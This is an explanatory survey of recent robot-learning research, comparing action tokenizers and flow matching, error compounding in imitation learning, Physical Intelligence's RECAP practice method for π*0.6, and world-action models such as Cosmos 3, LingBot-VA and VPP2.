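π0 and π0-FAST differ in more than the form of their actions. One generates a whole chunk together with a small network, and the other generates tokens in sequence with a large one. In October 2026, Yi and colleagues tried to separate these factors. They trained several action heads, the part of a model that outputs actions, on the same PaliGemma backbone and the same recordings. Each head predicted chunks of 24 actions. The token heads used 512 plain bins per coordinate. The test had 50 simulated kitchen tasks with ten attempts at each, and the researchers ran it five times. They also repeated most of it with a backbone taken from π0.5.

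| How the head predicts a chunk | Success, π0 backbone | Success, π0.5 backbone |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous values in one pass | 38.8% | 42.4% |
| Continuous values by flow matching | 52.7% | 58.2% |
| All tokens in one pass | 49.2% | 55.8% |
| Tokens one time step after another | 48.3% | – |
| Tokens refined from random ones | 53.9% | 60.2% |

The last method, discrete flow, is denoising applied to tokens. It starts with a random token in every position and replaces them over several rounds, and it is trained with cross-entropy to predict the correct tokens. It scored slightly higher than flow matching on continuous values, but the gap is within the variation between test runs. Tokens also did well on three tasks with real robots, including taking the cap off a pen. This is good evidence that robots don't need continuous predictions. But the method closest to next-token prediction, which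 predicts tokens one time step after another, did not score best, so the study isn't evidence that next-token prediction is better than denoising.

A model that predicts all tokens in one pass can choose tokens that conflict, because it chooses each one independently. Suppose some demonstrators move an arm around a cup on the left and others on the right. If left is slightly more probable for the first half of the chunk and right for the second, choosing the most probable token each time sends the arm into the cup. Yi and colleagues call this factorization error. Refining the tokens over several rounds reduces it, because the model can base each round on its earlier choices.

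A technique called guidance also helps. During training, the head sometimes has to predict without the observation. In use, it favours actions that the observation makes more likely than usual:

p_guided(k) ∝ p(k | observation)^(1+λ) ÷ p(k | no observation)^λ

Suppose one action has a probability of 0.45 with or without the observation, and another has 0.40 with it and 0.20 without. At λ = 2, the first gets a weight of 0.45³/0.45² = 0.45 and the second gets 0.40³/0.20² = 1.6, so the second ranks higher. With this setting, the success rate rose from 27.1% to 49.2% for tokens predicted in one pass, but only from 52.3% to 53.9% for discrete flow. For tokens predicted one time step after another, it rose from 42.8% to 48.3% even though the average position error on recordings grew from 18.4 to 24.4 mm, so an open-loop score would have ranked the better controller lower.

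The heads had similar errors on recordings, so precision, the usual argument for continuous values, did not explain the results. Continuous regression failed mainly by smoothing out movement and reacting too weakly. Yi and colleagues compared pairs of moments four steps apart in the same demonstration. Between the two moments, the chunk predicted by continuous regression changed 58% as much as the expert's. The figure was 63% for continuous flow matching, 70% for discrete flow and 94% for tokens in one pass.

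Discrete flow gained no advantage from FAST here, succeeding in 46.2% of attempts with it and 53.9% with plain bins. This need not contradict Pertsch and colleagues, whose models predicted tokens in sequence and always received the correct earlier ones during training. Discrete flow trains on chunks that mix correct tokens with random ones, which may make copying a less reliable shortcut. A comparison that Yi and colleagues cite also suggests that predicting in sequence hurts performance. On LIBERO, bins succeeded in 94.2% of attempts when predicted in parallel and 81.2% when predicted in sequence, while continuous denoising succeeded in 94.9%. In another study they cite, however, parallel bins reached only 90.2%, against 95.3% for continuous regression. Predicting tokens in sequence may therefore explain much of their poor reputation, but not all of it.

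### A more accurate tokenizer can give a worse robot

Developers often judge a tokenizer by how accurately it restores the original actions. In September 2026, Yang and colleagues tested whether this accuracy predicts success. They compressed chunks of 112 numbers (16 steps with 7 values each) into 14 tokens in three ways. The first was FAST's cosine transform without the byte-pair step. The second was principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of coordinates that vary most in the recordings. The third was an autoencoder, a small neural network trained to compress and restore the chunks. For each method, they trained the same 4-billion-parameter VLA to predict the tokens in order.

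| Tokenizer | Reconstruction error | Success, first training run | Success, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine transform | 0.0091 | 86.2% | 86.2% |
| Principal components | 0.0083 | 80.0% | 83.2% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0053 | 82.7% | – |

The autoencoder had by far the smallest reconstruction error but not the highest success rate. A small change to one of its tokens also altered the decoded action about 30% more than with the other two tokenizers. The cosine transform reconstructed actions least accurately, but its tokens were more predictable than those from principal components, with an average uncertainty of 5.9 bits per token compared with 6.7.

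The ranking is uncertain. Principal components came out ahead in one of the three training runs, and the autoencoder had only one run. Yang and colleagues tested only one family of simulated tasks. They also tested the policies on one task missing from their training, and all six that used the cosine transform or principal components failed it in all 50 attempts.

Later tokenizers address some of these weaknesses. *FASTer* (2025) speeds up generation by learning a compact codebook and predicting its tokens in blocks. *ActionPiece* (2026) trains its tokenizer to preserve the order of physically similar actions, so a wrong token that is close to the right one should do less harm.

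### Why small errors sometimes grow

Foster and colleagues found that, with the logarithmic loss, longer tasks need not require more demonstrations. This is compatible with the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that errors can grow exponentially, because the two results rest on different assumptions about what a model can match.

Foster and colleagues' guarantee requires the model to reproduce the expert's choices exactly, with high probability. A model can do this when the choices are words, but with continuous actions it can come very close to the expert without ever matching it exactly. Simchowitz and colleagues give the example of learning a smooth curve from n samples. The learner's typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but its chance of hitting the exact value stays at zero. A guarantee based on exact matches is then useless, and the robot's performance depends on how it responds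 to small deviations.

Suppose an arm has drifted a distance d from the demonstrated path, and the drift shrinks by 10% per step if the policy ignores it. The demonstrator never drifted, so the recordings don't show how to respond. If the cloned policy pushes the wrong way by 15% of d, the drift grows by 5% per step and is 131 times as large after 100 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues' lower bound has the same form. For the hardest systems they construct,

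error in use ≥ constant × 1.05ᴴ × error achievable on recordings

where H is the number of steps. The growth stops at a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. The bound assumes a smooth policy that responds only to the current state, with no randomness or a kind of randomness that is the same in every state. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to actions. With that knowledge, it could choose only among policies that keep the system stable. For those policies, the same paper gives an upper limit:

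error in use ≤ C/(1 − ρ) × (2 + L) × error on recordings

Here ρ is the share of a disturbance that remains after each step, L is the limit on how sharply the policy can react to a change, and C is a constant of the system. If C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, the policy's error in use is at most 30 times its total error on the recordings, however long the task lasts.

Errors can still accumulate when actions are turned into tokens. Even a model that always predicts the right bin sends the robot to the bin's centre, which is up to 0.2 mm off in the earlier example. If that error recurs at every step, the total never exceeds 2 mm when the existing drift shrinks by 10% per step, but it passes half a metre after 100 steps when the drift grows by 5% per step. Yi and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Haoqun Cao and Tengyang Xie that the effect of rounding grows only polynomially with the task's length if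 the system is stable and the policy meets a smoothness condition. Plain bins worked in Yi's tests, which suggests that those tasks are closer to the stable case, although the robot also replanned from new images after every chunk.

Action chunks help because the robot doesn't react to its own drift while it carries out a chunk. A wrongly learned reaction therefore can't amplify the drift at every step, and in a stable system the drift fades in the meantime. In Simchowitz and colleagues' simulation of such a system, taking no action at all eventually gave smaller errors than any of the learned policies, including those with chunks, though a policy that takes no action can't do a task like folding a shirt. During a chunk, the robot also can't respond to anything unexpected, and drift can grow if the system is unstable without constant correction. This theory is only part of the explanation,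 since Lazzati and colleagues found that chunks also help a policy imitate the delay in human reactions.

Varied demonstrations address the cause more directly. If the recordings include small deviations in every direction, they also show how the expert corrects them, and the clone can learn those corrections. Black and colleagues gave a similar reason for training π0 in two stages. Selected demonstrations teach the robot to do a task fluently but contain few mistakes, while the larger, messier collection shows how to recover from them. The researchers presented this as an intuition and did not measure the effect of the recoveries separately.

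## π*0.6: robot practice with rewards and corrections

Some of π0's recordings showed how to recover from mistakes made by the people controlling the robots, but a trained robot also makes mistakes of its own. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π*0.6, a robot model that learns from demonstrations first and then improves by attempting the task itself.

According to Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π\*0.6* (2025), demonstrations can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but getting it to succeed every time is very hard. Practice adds the situations that demonstrations lack. However, a record of the robot's attempts doesn't show what it should have done instead, and a policy trained to predict its own past actions would repeat its mistakes. The company's method, RECAP, therefore adds corrections from a person who sometimes takes over, and a reward based on whether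 the robot finishes and how quickly.

### How RECAP works

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, used a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters and an action expert with 860 million. They trained both parts with knowledge insulation, in six steps:

1. The model learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several kinds of robot. A smaller network, the value function, learns to predict how long a task will still take.
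2. The model trains further on demonstrations of one task, such as making espresso.
3. The robot attempts the task hundreds of times, and people label each attempt a success or a failure.
4. During some attempts, an operator watches and takes over by remote control when something goes wrong.
5. The value function trains on all the data collected for the task, and a program uses it to label the robot's actions as better or worse than a set standard.
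6. The model trains on the same data to predict the actions, with these labels as an extra input.

Steps 3 to 6 can be repeated. Each round starts from the pretrained networks instead of the latest ones, which the researchers found helps avoid drift.

The corrections resemble DAgger, except that the expert takes over only when needed instead of labelling every situation. Amin and colleagues consider them useful for fixing large mistakes but not for refining details. Taking over disrupts the task, and even a skilled operator can't easily show a robot how to move slightly faster than people do.

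### Value and advantage

The robot gets a reward of −1 for every time step. A successful attempt ends with a reward of 0 and a failed one with a large penalty. The value of a situation is the total reward that the robot can expect from then on:

V(o) = average of (r_t + r_t₊₁ + … + r_T), given observation o at step t

If success is certain, this value is minus the expected number of steps left. The value function learns it from finished attempts, where the true total is known. It sorts the totals into 201 bins and trains with cross-entropy, so it also learns by predicting, but the target is an outcome instead of an action.

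The advantage measures whether the robot did better than expected. During practice, RECAP calculates it over 50 steps, which last one second:

A = (sum of the next 50 rewards) + V(o_t₊₅₀) − V(o_t)

Suppose the robot is reaching for the portafilter, the handled basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. The value is −2,000, which means an expected 40 more seconds of work. If the robot gets a good grip during the next second, the value might rise to −1,900. The advantage is then −50 − 1,900 + 2,000 = 50, because the robot made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps. If it grips the portafilter at a bad angle, the value might fall to −2,600, giving an advantage of −50 − 2,600 + 2,000 = −650. With a threshold of 20, the good grip gets a positive label and the bad one a negative label.

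The value function helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a result. A portafilter may not jam until many seconds after a bad grip, and the only human label comes at the end of the attempt. But earlier attempts that began with a bad grip usually took a long time or failed, so the value function has learned to give a low value right after a bad grip.

The researchers generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the practice data counted as positive. For T-shirts and shorts, they lowered this to about 10%, because the robot already folded them reliably but slowly, and a stricter threshold favours faster actions. They always labelled human corrections as positive because they assumed that experts make good corrections.

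### Asking for the better actions

The model receives the label as text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". It learns to predict both good and bad actions. When it controls the robot, the label is always positive.

This works because better actions are more common among the positive examples than in the data as a whole. Suppose the robot used a good grip in 40% of its attempts and a poor one in 60%, and that 70% of the good grips and 20% of the poor ones were labeled positive. Positive examples then make up 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40% of the data, and 0.28/0.40 = 70% of them show the good grip. A model that has learned the proportions in the positive examples uses the good grip 70% of the time, up from 40%.

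Training omits the label from 30% of the examples, so the model also learns what the robot usually does. This allows the same guidance that Yi and colleagues use, with the advantage label in place of the observation. At λ = 1 in Yi and colleagues' formula, the share of good grips would rise from 70% to 89%. Amin and colleagues warn that strong guidance can make the robot's movements too aggressive, and they mainly did not use it.

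### What the robots gained

Physical Intelligence ran all the tests itself, on a robot with two arms and three cameras. The table compares the final models with the same models after training on demonstrations of the task but before practice. Throughput is the number of successes per hour.

| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Change after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Throughput up 50% |
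| Fold varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 attempts without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 attempts without corrections, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with | Throughput about doubled |

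Throughput can double without a dramatic change in reliability. A robot that takes two minutes per attempt and succeeds half the time completes 15 tasks an hour. If it takes 90 seconds and succeeds three quarters of the time, it completes 30.

The final success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. On the box task, throughput fell after the first round of practice and improved only after the second. Most of the remaining failures on that task happened because the robot ran out of time.

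The final models also did better than π0.5 and the version of π0.6 trained only by imitation. But neither had trained specifically on the target task, so the comparison with the same model before practice is more informative.

The company also demonstrated long runs. Amin and colleagues report 13 hours of espresso making, while the announcement describes a run from 5:30 in the morning to 11:30 at night, which would be 18 hours. The robot also folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry over more than two hours in a home new to it, and assembled 59 boxes for chocolates in a factory. These runs show that the robots could work for hours without a breakdown, but they don't replace a measured success rate.

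### Practice data or advantage labels?

RECAP changes both the data and the way the model learns from them. To test the learning method, the researchers used the same practice data to train with two standard alternatives on the T-shirt and shorts task. Advantage-weighted regression imitates all the actions but gives better ones more weight. The resulting robot succeeded fairly often but was slow. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, directly makes actions with a high advantage more likely. It was stable only when each update was kept small, and it performed much worse than RECAP. So the data alone don't explain the improvement, although this was only one task and PPO normally works with fresher data than a robot can supply.

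The conference version by Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) adds a test of the practice data. A model trained without the robot's autonomous attempts folded T-shirts and shorts less well. It isn't clear whether this model was trained on any corrections, because the researchers describe the data for this task as including corrections in one place and as purely autonomous in another. They found that whether corrections or autonomous attempts helped more depended on the task, and that using both generally worked best.

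Another experiment aimed only to stop the robot from folding an orange T-shirt with the collar facing down, which it often did. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. Amin and colleagues attribute this to autonomous practice alone. But the appendix of their 2025 version lists 658 correction episodes for this experiment, so the result is weak evidence that rewards are enough without corrections. The two rounds on T-shirts and shorts are better evidence.

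No experiment gave another robot an equal amount of extra demonstrations instead of practice. People spent many hours supervising, correcting and labelling the practice, and could have recorded more demonstrations in that time. The results therefore show that practice helps after demonstrations, but not that it helps more than further demonstrations would have. Ross and colleagues' kart experiment is stronger evidence on this point, because more laps by the human driver made no difference there.

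### What people still supplied

RECAP relied heavily on human supervision. People demonstrated each task, labelled every attempt, corrected mistakes and reset the scene between attempts. To label success, annotators judged qualities such as how neatly a shirt was folded or whether a box was damaged, and the researchers combined these ratings into one label.

The robot also did little deliberate exploration. It tried new things only through random variation in its actions or when an operator showed it another way. If neither produced a better method, there was no example of one to label as positive. Each model practised and was tested in the same setting, so the gains don't show that practice on one task helps with others.

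### Is this still prediction?

The case is ambiguous because every network in RECAP trains on a prediction loss. The policy's loss falls when it gives the recorded action a higher probability, even if that action was bad, as long as it is labelled as bad. An engineer looking only at the training code might well call this behaviour cloning with one extra input, the label.

But the label contains information that no recording of movements provides, because it depends on people's judgement of success and on a penalty for every second that passes. The data also come from situations that the robot's own actions led to. Under the definitions used for the earlier cases, RECAP therefore supports the claim that prediction is enough as pretraining, but counts against the claim that it is enough with no other training signal. Whether reward-conditioned prediction could be a single objective for general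 intelligence is a separate question.

### Can more demonstrations replace practice?

More recordings can also bring large gains without rewards. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence reported a test with Weave, a company whose robots fold laundry. The test compared two versions of π0.6. Both had ordinary supervised fine-tuning, but only one had Weave's data in its pretraining. That version needed 50% fewer human interventions per load and had 42% fewer episodes of repeatedly missing a grasp.

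The highest success rates come from another robotics company, Generalist AI. Its *GEN-1* (April 2026) describes a model pretrained on more than half a million hours of human activity, recorded with wearable devices, and no robot data. Each new task then required only about an hour of robot data. The table gives success rates from the company's own tests.

| Task | GEN-0 without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
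|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

GEN-1 also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without help. It folded a box in about 12 seconds. π0 took roughly 34 seconds with an identical box, and π*0.6 took about as long as π0 with a similar one.

These results don't show that enough human data makes practice unnecessary. Generalist lists reinforcement learning and human guidance among GEN-1's ingredients, and credits learning from experience with part of its speed, but doesn't report how well GEN-1 does without them. The difference between the two GEN-0 columns is clearer evidence for pretraining, which raised average success from 19% to 64%, though that is still far from reliable.

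Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, from August 2026, comes closer to testing demonstrations alone. The model receives one demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds as part of its input and performs the task without further training, much as a language model can continue a pattern from one example. In the company's tests on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet, it succeeded 59% of the time on average. After ten training updates on five minutes of demonstrations per task, the average was 83%.

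Generalist did not design the model or its training to learn from examples in this way. The model's error in predicting the next action on unseen recordings was still falling after eight months of pretraining. This is good evidence that predicting actions at scale produces skills that transfer quickly to new tasks. However, a robot that fails one attempt in six at a short task is not reliable, and the model that reached 99% had also learned from experience. So neither GEN model shows that demonstrations alone can match the gains from practice in making espresso and assembling boxes.

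### π0.7 learns from the specialists' practice

RECAP produced a separate specialist for each task. In April 2026, Physical Intelligence put the specialists' skills into a single model of about 5 billion parameters. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, which learns to predict actions by training on demonstrations, videos of people and the robots' own attempts, including those the specialists made during their reinforcement learning.

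π0.7 replaces the advantage label with a description of how well the robot performed. This includes the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment. People supply the quality scores and mark the mistakes. When the model controls a robot, the description specifies a fast attempt with top quality and no mistakes.

In the company's tests, this one model roughly matched the specialists' success rates at doing laundry, making espresso and building boxes, and it had higher throughput on varied laundry and box building. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) attributes this to distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce what others can do. The student in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* learned similarly, by predicting the actions of a teacher trained with rewards. In both cases, prediction was enough to transfer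 skills that reinforcement learning had helped create.

Ai and colleagues also separated the effect of the data from the effect of the labels more cleanly than the RECAP experiments did. They trained one version of π0.7 without the robots' autonomous attempts and another with those attempts but without the labels for quality and speed. Both did worse than the full model on all four tasks, especially in throughput. So the robots' own attempts were useful, but the model also needed labels indicating which ones were worth copying.

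The company's newer models are harder to assess. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (October 2026) introduced a service that lets other companies train its latest models on their own data, but it gives no success rates and doesn't name the newest model. It describes customers collecting demonstrations, training a model, testing it, and using its failures to decide which demonstrations to record next. The robot's mistakes therefore affect the training data even when training uses no reward.

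## Cosmos 3: predicting video and robot actions in one model

The π models learn mainly from recorded actions, and video generators learn from video. A world-action model learns from both, and predicts future video and the robot actions that go with it. Video is plentiful but robot recordings are scarce, so researchers hope the model can learn how scenes change from video and need robot data only to learn which commands produce those changes.

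NVIDIA's Cosmos 3, from June 2026, comes closest to a single model for everything. According to its technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), it can answer questions about pictures, generate images, video and sound, and control a robot. However, NVIDIA trained it with two objectives, next-token prediction for language and flow matching for everything else.

### Two sequences and two sets of parameters

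Cosmos 3 divides its tokens into two subsequences, the first for text and any pictures the model has to interpret, and the second for video, sound and actions. In the second, the parts the model has to generate start as noise, while parts already known, such as an opening picture, have no noise added.

Each subsequence has its own parameters. The Nano version has 16 billion, in two transformers of 8 billion, and the Super version has 64 billion, in two of 32 billion. In both versions, the two halves start from the parameters of Qwen3-VL, Alibaba's vision-language model. They are connected only through attention, the operation that lets a transformer use information from other tokens:

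- A language token can use only the language part of the sequence, up to its own position.
- A video, sound or action token can use the whole language part and everything in its own part.

Text such as "pick up the cup" can therefore affect the generated video and actions, but the generated video can't affect the text. NVIDIA also froze the language half while pretraining the other half on images, video and sound. This protects the model's language ability, much as knowledge insulation does in the π models, but it also prevents this training from improving that ability. Emu3.5 is more unified in this respect, because it trains a single set of parameters on both pictures and words with one loss.

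Video, sound and actions also have different rates, so NVIDIA gives their tokens positions in real time. The distance from one token to the next is

step = 6 ÷ (time steps per second)

The encoder compresses four frames into one, so video at 24 frames a second has six time steps per second, and its position increases by 1 at each time step. For a robot that acts 15 times a second, the position increases by 0.4 with each action. Both advance by six a second, so an action and the frames that show its effect get nearby positions.

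### A common format for cars, robots and hands

A steering command and a joint angle have little in common, so NVIDIA describes most actions by the movement they cause. If T is the position and orientation of a camera or gripper, the action is the change between two moments, measured from the earlier viewpoint:

ΔTₜ = Tₜ₋₁⁻¹ Tₜ

A car that faces east and drives from (10, 5) to (12, 5) moves two metres forward, and a car that faces north and drives from (10, 5) to (10, 7) does too. Both cars take the same action, although their map coordinates change differently.

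An action can include the movement of the main camera, the movement of the hands or grippers, and the state of the grasp. For a car, it includes only the camera movement. Recordings of people include the movements of the head and both wrists and the positions of the fingertips, while robot recordings include how far the gripper is open. Each action is a list of numbers whose length depends on the type of body, so each type has its own small layers that convert the list to tokens and back, while all types share the rest of the network.

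NVIDIA introduced actions after pretraining, in a stage called mid-training. The action data covered 61,300 hours. Two thirds showed people's hands, filmed from a head-mounted camera, and 10,000 hours came from cars. Another 4,600 hours were ordinary videos from which software had estimated the camera's movement. Only 5,400 hours, or 9%, came from robots, and these included failed attempts.

### Recovering an action from video

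The same network can do three jobs, depending on which tokens start as noise:

- In forward dynamics, the actions are clean and the future video is noisy, so the network works as a world model.
- In inverse dynamics, the video is clean and the actions are noisy, so the network infers which actions caused the visible changes.
- As a policy, the network denoises the actions and the future video together.

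With inverse dynamics, a model can get actions from a predicted video. Suppose the current picture shows an open gripper 10 cm to the right of a cup, and the predicted picture shows it 8 cm away and slightly more closed. The action is then to move 2 cm to the left and close the gripper a little. The network learns this calculation from recordings that contain both pictures and actions.

NVIDIA tested inverse dynamics on six-second driving clips, after further training on similar clips. The larger model reconstructed the car's path with an average error of 0.90 metres. DepthAnything3, a general program for estimating depth and camera position, had an error of 9.29 metres, but it hadn't trained on NVIDIA's driving data. A Cosmos 3 model that had the same driving training but skipped mid-training is a fairer comparison, and its error was 1.32 metres.

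For forward dynamics, the model received one picture and 16 robot actions and predicted the next 16 frames. NVIDIA compared these with the real video using PSNR, a logarithmic score on which a three-point gain means about half the squared error. Cosmos 3 Super scored 26.04, against 22.69 without mid-training and 22.99 for Ctrl-World, a specialised model. This is good evidence that mid-training on actions helps with prediction over about a second. It is weaker evidence about longer predictions, in which several futures may be equally plausible.

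### The robot policy

NVIDIA made a policy by training Cosmos 3 Nano further on Droid, about 350 hours of recordings from 564 real scenes. The policy predicts the next 32 actions, which last about two seconds, along with the video. NVIDIA then tested it on RoboLab, a set of 120 simulated tasks with three versions of each instruction. All the policies in the table had trained on Droid. DreamZero is another world-action model.

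| Policy | Vague instruction | Default instruction | Specific instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 20.6% | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano without mid-training | 16.7% | 28.1% | 30.2% |
| π0.5 | 15.2% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| DreamZero | 14.9% | 25.7% | 23.9% |

Cosmos 3 beat π0.5 by 39.7% to 28.1%, but without mid-training (second row) it did only about as well as π0.5, a much smaller model that doesn't predict video. So pretraining on trillions of video tokens did not produce a better policy than π0.5 until NVIDIA added mid-training. Mid-training included both action data and selected videos of robots, so the comparison doesn't show which helped more. The action data also included recordings from Droid, which gave the full model extra practice with the robot used in the test.

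Mid-training also introduced all three uses of the network at once. The gains in the driving, forward-prediction and policy tests show that the mixture transfers to each use, but not that learning one use improves another. To show that, NVIDIA would have to remove one use at a time while keeping the amount of data the same.

In the table, vague instructions cut the success rates of both Cosmos 3 and π0.5 almost in half. This suggests that Cosmos 3's large language half didn't make its policy noticeably more robust to vague wording. The comparison doesn't test whether planning in words would help. Work on a later system, VPP2, tested that more directly.

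### LingBot-VA predicts the video first

Cosmos 3 denoises video and actions together, but LingBot-VA, from the company Robbyant, predicts the video first and then works out the actions. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control*, arranged each recording as one sequence in time order, with four actions between successive video steps. The robot repeats this loop:

1. The model predicts the next few video steps from the earlier images and actions.
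2. A smaller action network infers the actions that would lead to the predicted images.
3. The robot carries out these actions.
4. Real camera images replace the predicted ones in the model's history.

For a single step, with z for the compressed images and a for the actions, the two predictions are

ẑₜ₊₁ ∼ p(z | z₁, …, zₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

aₜ ∼ g(a | ẑₜ₊₁, z₁, …, zₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The second prediction also uses the history, because two pictures may not show everything that matters, such as whether the robot has already grasped an object.

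Training uses teacher forcing. Li and colleagues point out that this suits a robot better than a video generator, because the robot's camera keeps supplying real images. These images stop errors in the predicted video from accumulating, but the robot's own mistakes can still compound.

LingBot-VA has 5.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 16,000 hours of data. After fine-tuning on 50 demonstrations of each of six real tasks, including making breakfast and folding clothes, it succeeded 59.2% of the time on average, compared with 39.2% for π0.5 with the same demonstrations. It scored 98.5% on LIBERO. On RoboTwin, a simulator with 50 tasks for two-armed robots, it scored 92.0% in fixed scenes and 91.1% in varied ones, compared with 82.7% and 76.8% for π0.5.

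The long history helped in two memory tests. In one, the robot had to wipe a plate exactly six times. In the other, it had to remember which of two boxes it had already searched. LingBot-VA always succeeded, while π0.5 succeeded about half the time. But a long history can mislead a policy, as de Haan and colleagues found with copied actions. Li and colleagues warn that their model may fail when a person undoes part of the task, because it can rely too heavily on how events usually unfold in the recordings.

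Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Next Forcing* that neighbouring stretches of video look so similar that a model can achieve most of its reduction in loss by repeating the previous stretch. Pertsch and colleagues found the same weakness in binned actions at high control rates. To discourage copying, Xu and colleagues added small networks that predict up to three stretches further ahead. At 50 frames a second, their model matched LingBot-VA's 45,000-step performance after 20,000 training steps. Its final RoboTwin scores were 94.1% and 93.5%.

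### A correct video with the wrong action

A robot that scores well on familiar tasks may still fail when those tasks are recombined. For example, it may learn to put cream cheese in a bowl and to put a bowl on a cabinet, yet fail to put the cream cheese on the cabinet. Mishra, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested such new combinations in LIBERO in *Understanding and Mitigating the Video-Action Generalization Gap via Temporal Ratio*. Cosmos Policy, Fast-WAM and DiT4DiT are robot policies built on video models. The last row comes from VPP2's developers, who used the same tests.

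| Policy | Familiar tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 26.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 10.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 9.4% |
| DiT4DiT | 98.6% | 6.4% |
| Mishra and colleagues' policy | 94.0% | 59.4% |
| VPP2 | 98.8% | 63.9% |

The first three video-based policies did worse on new combinations than π0.5, even though generalization is the main reason for using a video model. Mishra and colleagues found one cause in their own policy. The video model sometimes predicted the right outcome for a new task, but the action network did not use that prediction and produced a familiar movement instead. On familiar tasks, the action could be correct even when the predicted video was wrong.

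To measure how much the action network uses the prediction, they compared its attention to different frames:

temporal ratio = attention to predicted future frames ÷ attention to the current frame

Successful attempts generally had higher ratios. The ratio rose while the robot was choosing an object or destination, and fell during precise movements such as grasping. Mishra and colleagues therefore strengthened the influence of the instruction and the predicted video whenever the ratio rose. This increased the success rate on new combinations from 55.7% to 59.4% in simulation, and from 71.7% to 83.3% on a real two-armed robot.

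*Video Prediction Policy 2* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites this work to support its claim that simply adding action parts to a video model can badly damage the model's ability to generalize. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because in the clearest examples the model's video was still correct and the action network failed to use it.

Their system, VPP2, tries to protect the video model by training in three stages. It first learns to predict whole events from detailed descriptions, such as which hand picks up which cup and how. It then learns to predict a fixed eight-second stretch of robot video in a single denoising step, which takes about 0.12 seconds. In the third stage, Guo and colleagues add an action network. At first they freeze the video model's original parameters and train only a small set of adjustments to them.

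Predicting whole events made a large difference. When Guo and colleagues asked for videos of robots following 50 written instructions, an AI judge accepted 90% of VPP2's videos and 78% of Cosmos 3 Super's. It accepted only 42% from a version of VPP2 trained on fixed-length clips, which often ended before the described event did. Detailed captions and complete events evidently make video prediction more useful for control, although an AI judge's approval doesn't show that a robot could carry out the movement.

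On a real two-armed robot, VPP2 succeeded at 58.5% of tasks it had not been specifically fine-tuned for. π0.5 reached 40.0% and Fast-WAM 20.5% after training on the same robot recordings. VPP2 also scored 45.0% on LIBERO-Pro, which moves objects or changes the task, while π0.5 scored 11.0%. These results are strong, but VPP2 differs from its rivals in its captions, its video data, the length of its predictions and how it protects the video model, and the tests don't separate the effects of these differences.

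### PsiBorg uses next-token prediction throughout

All these systems generate video and actions by denoising. The closest robotic counterpart to a language model is PsiBorg, which Stanford researchers presented in November 2026. NeuroAI Lab's *Robot Capabilities as Probabilistic Inference over Next Token Prediction* describes a single transformer that predicts tokens for images, depth, pixel movement, camera position and actions. The transformer learns from internet video, videos of many robots, and recordings of a two-armed robot that include its actions.

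The developers get different robot abilities from the same model by changing its inputs and what it predicts. Given the current picture and a picture of the goal, PsiBorg first predicts how long it will take to reach the goal, then predicts the next actions. The predicted time can also measure progress, since it should shrink as the task advances. Given actions instead of a goal picture, the model can simulate what happens next. According to NeuroAI Lab, predicting the time first produces much better actions than using the goal picture alone.

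PsiBorg would be the most direct test of whether next-token prediction can do what Cosmos 3 does with two objectives. So far, its developers have published demonstration videos, which show that the approach can control a robot, but no success rates to show how reliably. They list the paper, code and model as coming soon.

### AdaPolicy learns foresight from actions

A policy may not need to predict future images at all. Yang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *AdaPolicy*, trained a policy to predict the current chunk of actions together with an updated internal state. A second network then has to predict the following chunk from that state, without receiving a new picture. The loss is

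loss = error on the current chunk + γ × error on the next chunk

where γ is between 0.5 and 0.8. The second network is a slowly updated copy of the first and does not learn directly from its own errors. To reduce them, the policy has to put information about the near future into the state. The second network is unnecessary once training ends, so it doesn't slow the robot down.

The table compares AdaPolicy with a policy that has the same design and data but predicts only the current chunk.

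| Test | Current chunk only | AdaPolicy |
|---|---|---|
| Six real tasks | 77.0% | 86.3% |
| MetaWorld, 50 simulated tasks | 67.8% | 81.2% |
| RoboTwin, fixed scenes | 64.4% | 84.9% |
| LIBERO | 92.1% | 95.2% |

Planning further ahead does not seem to explain the benefit alone. Predicting one chunk twice as long reached only 74.3% on MetaWorld, and a chunk three times as long reached 60.4%. Training the state to match features of the real future image, a form of latent prediction, gave 68.8%.

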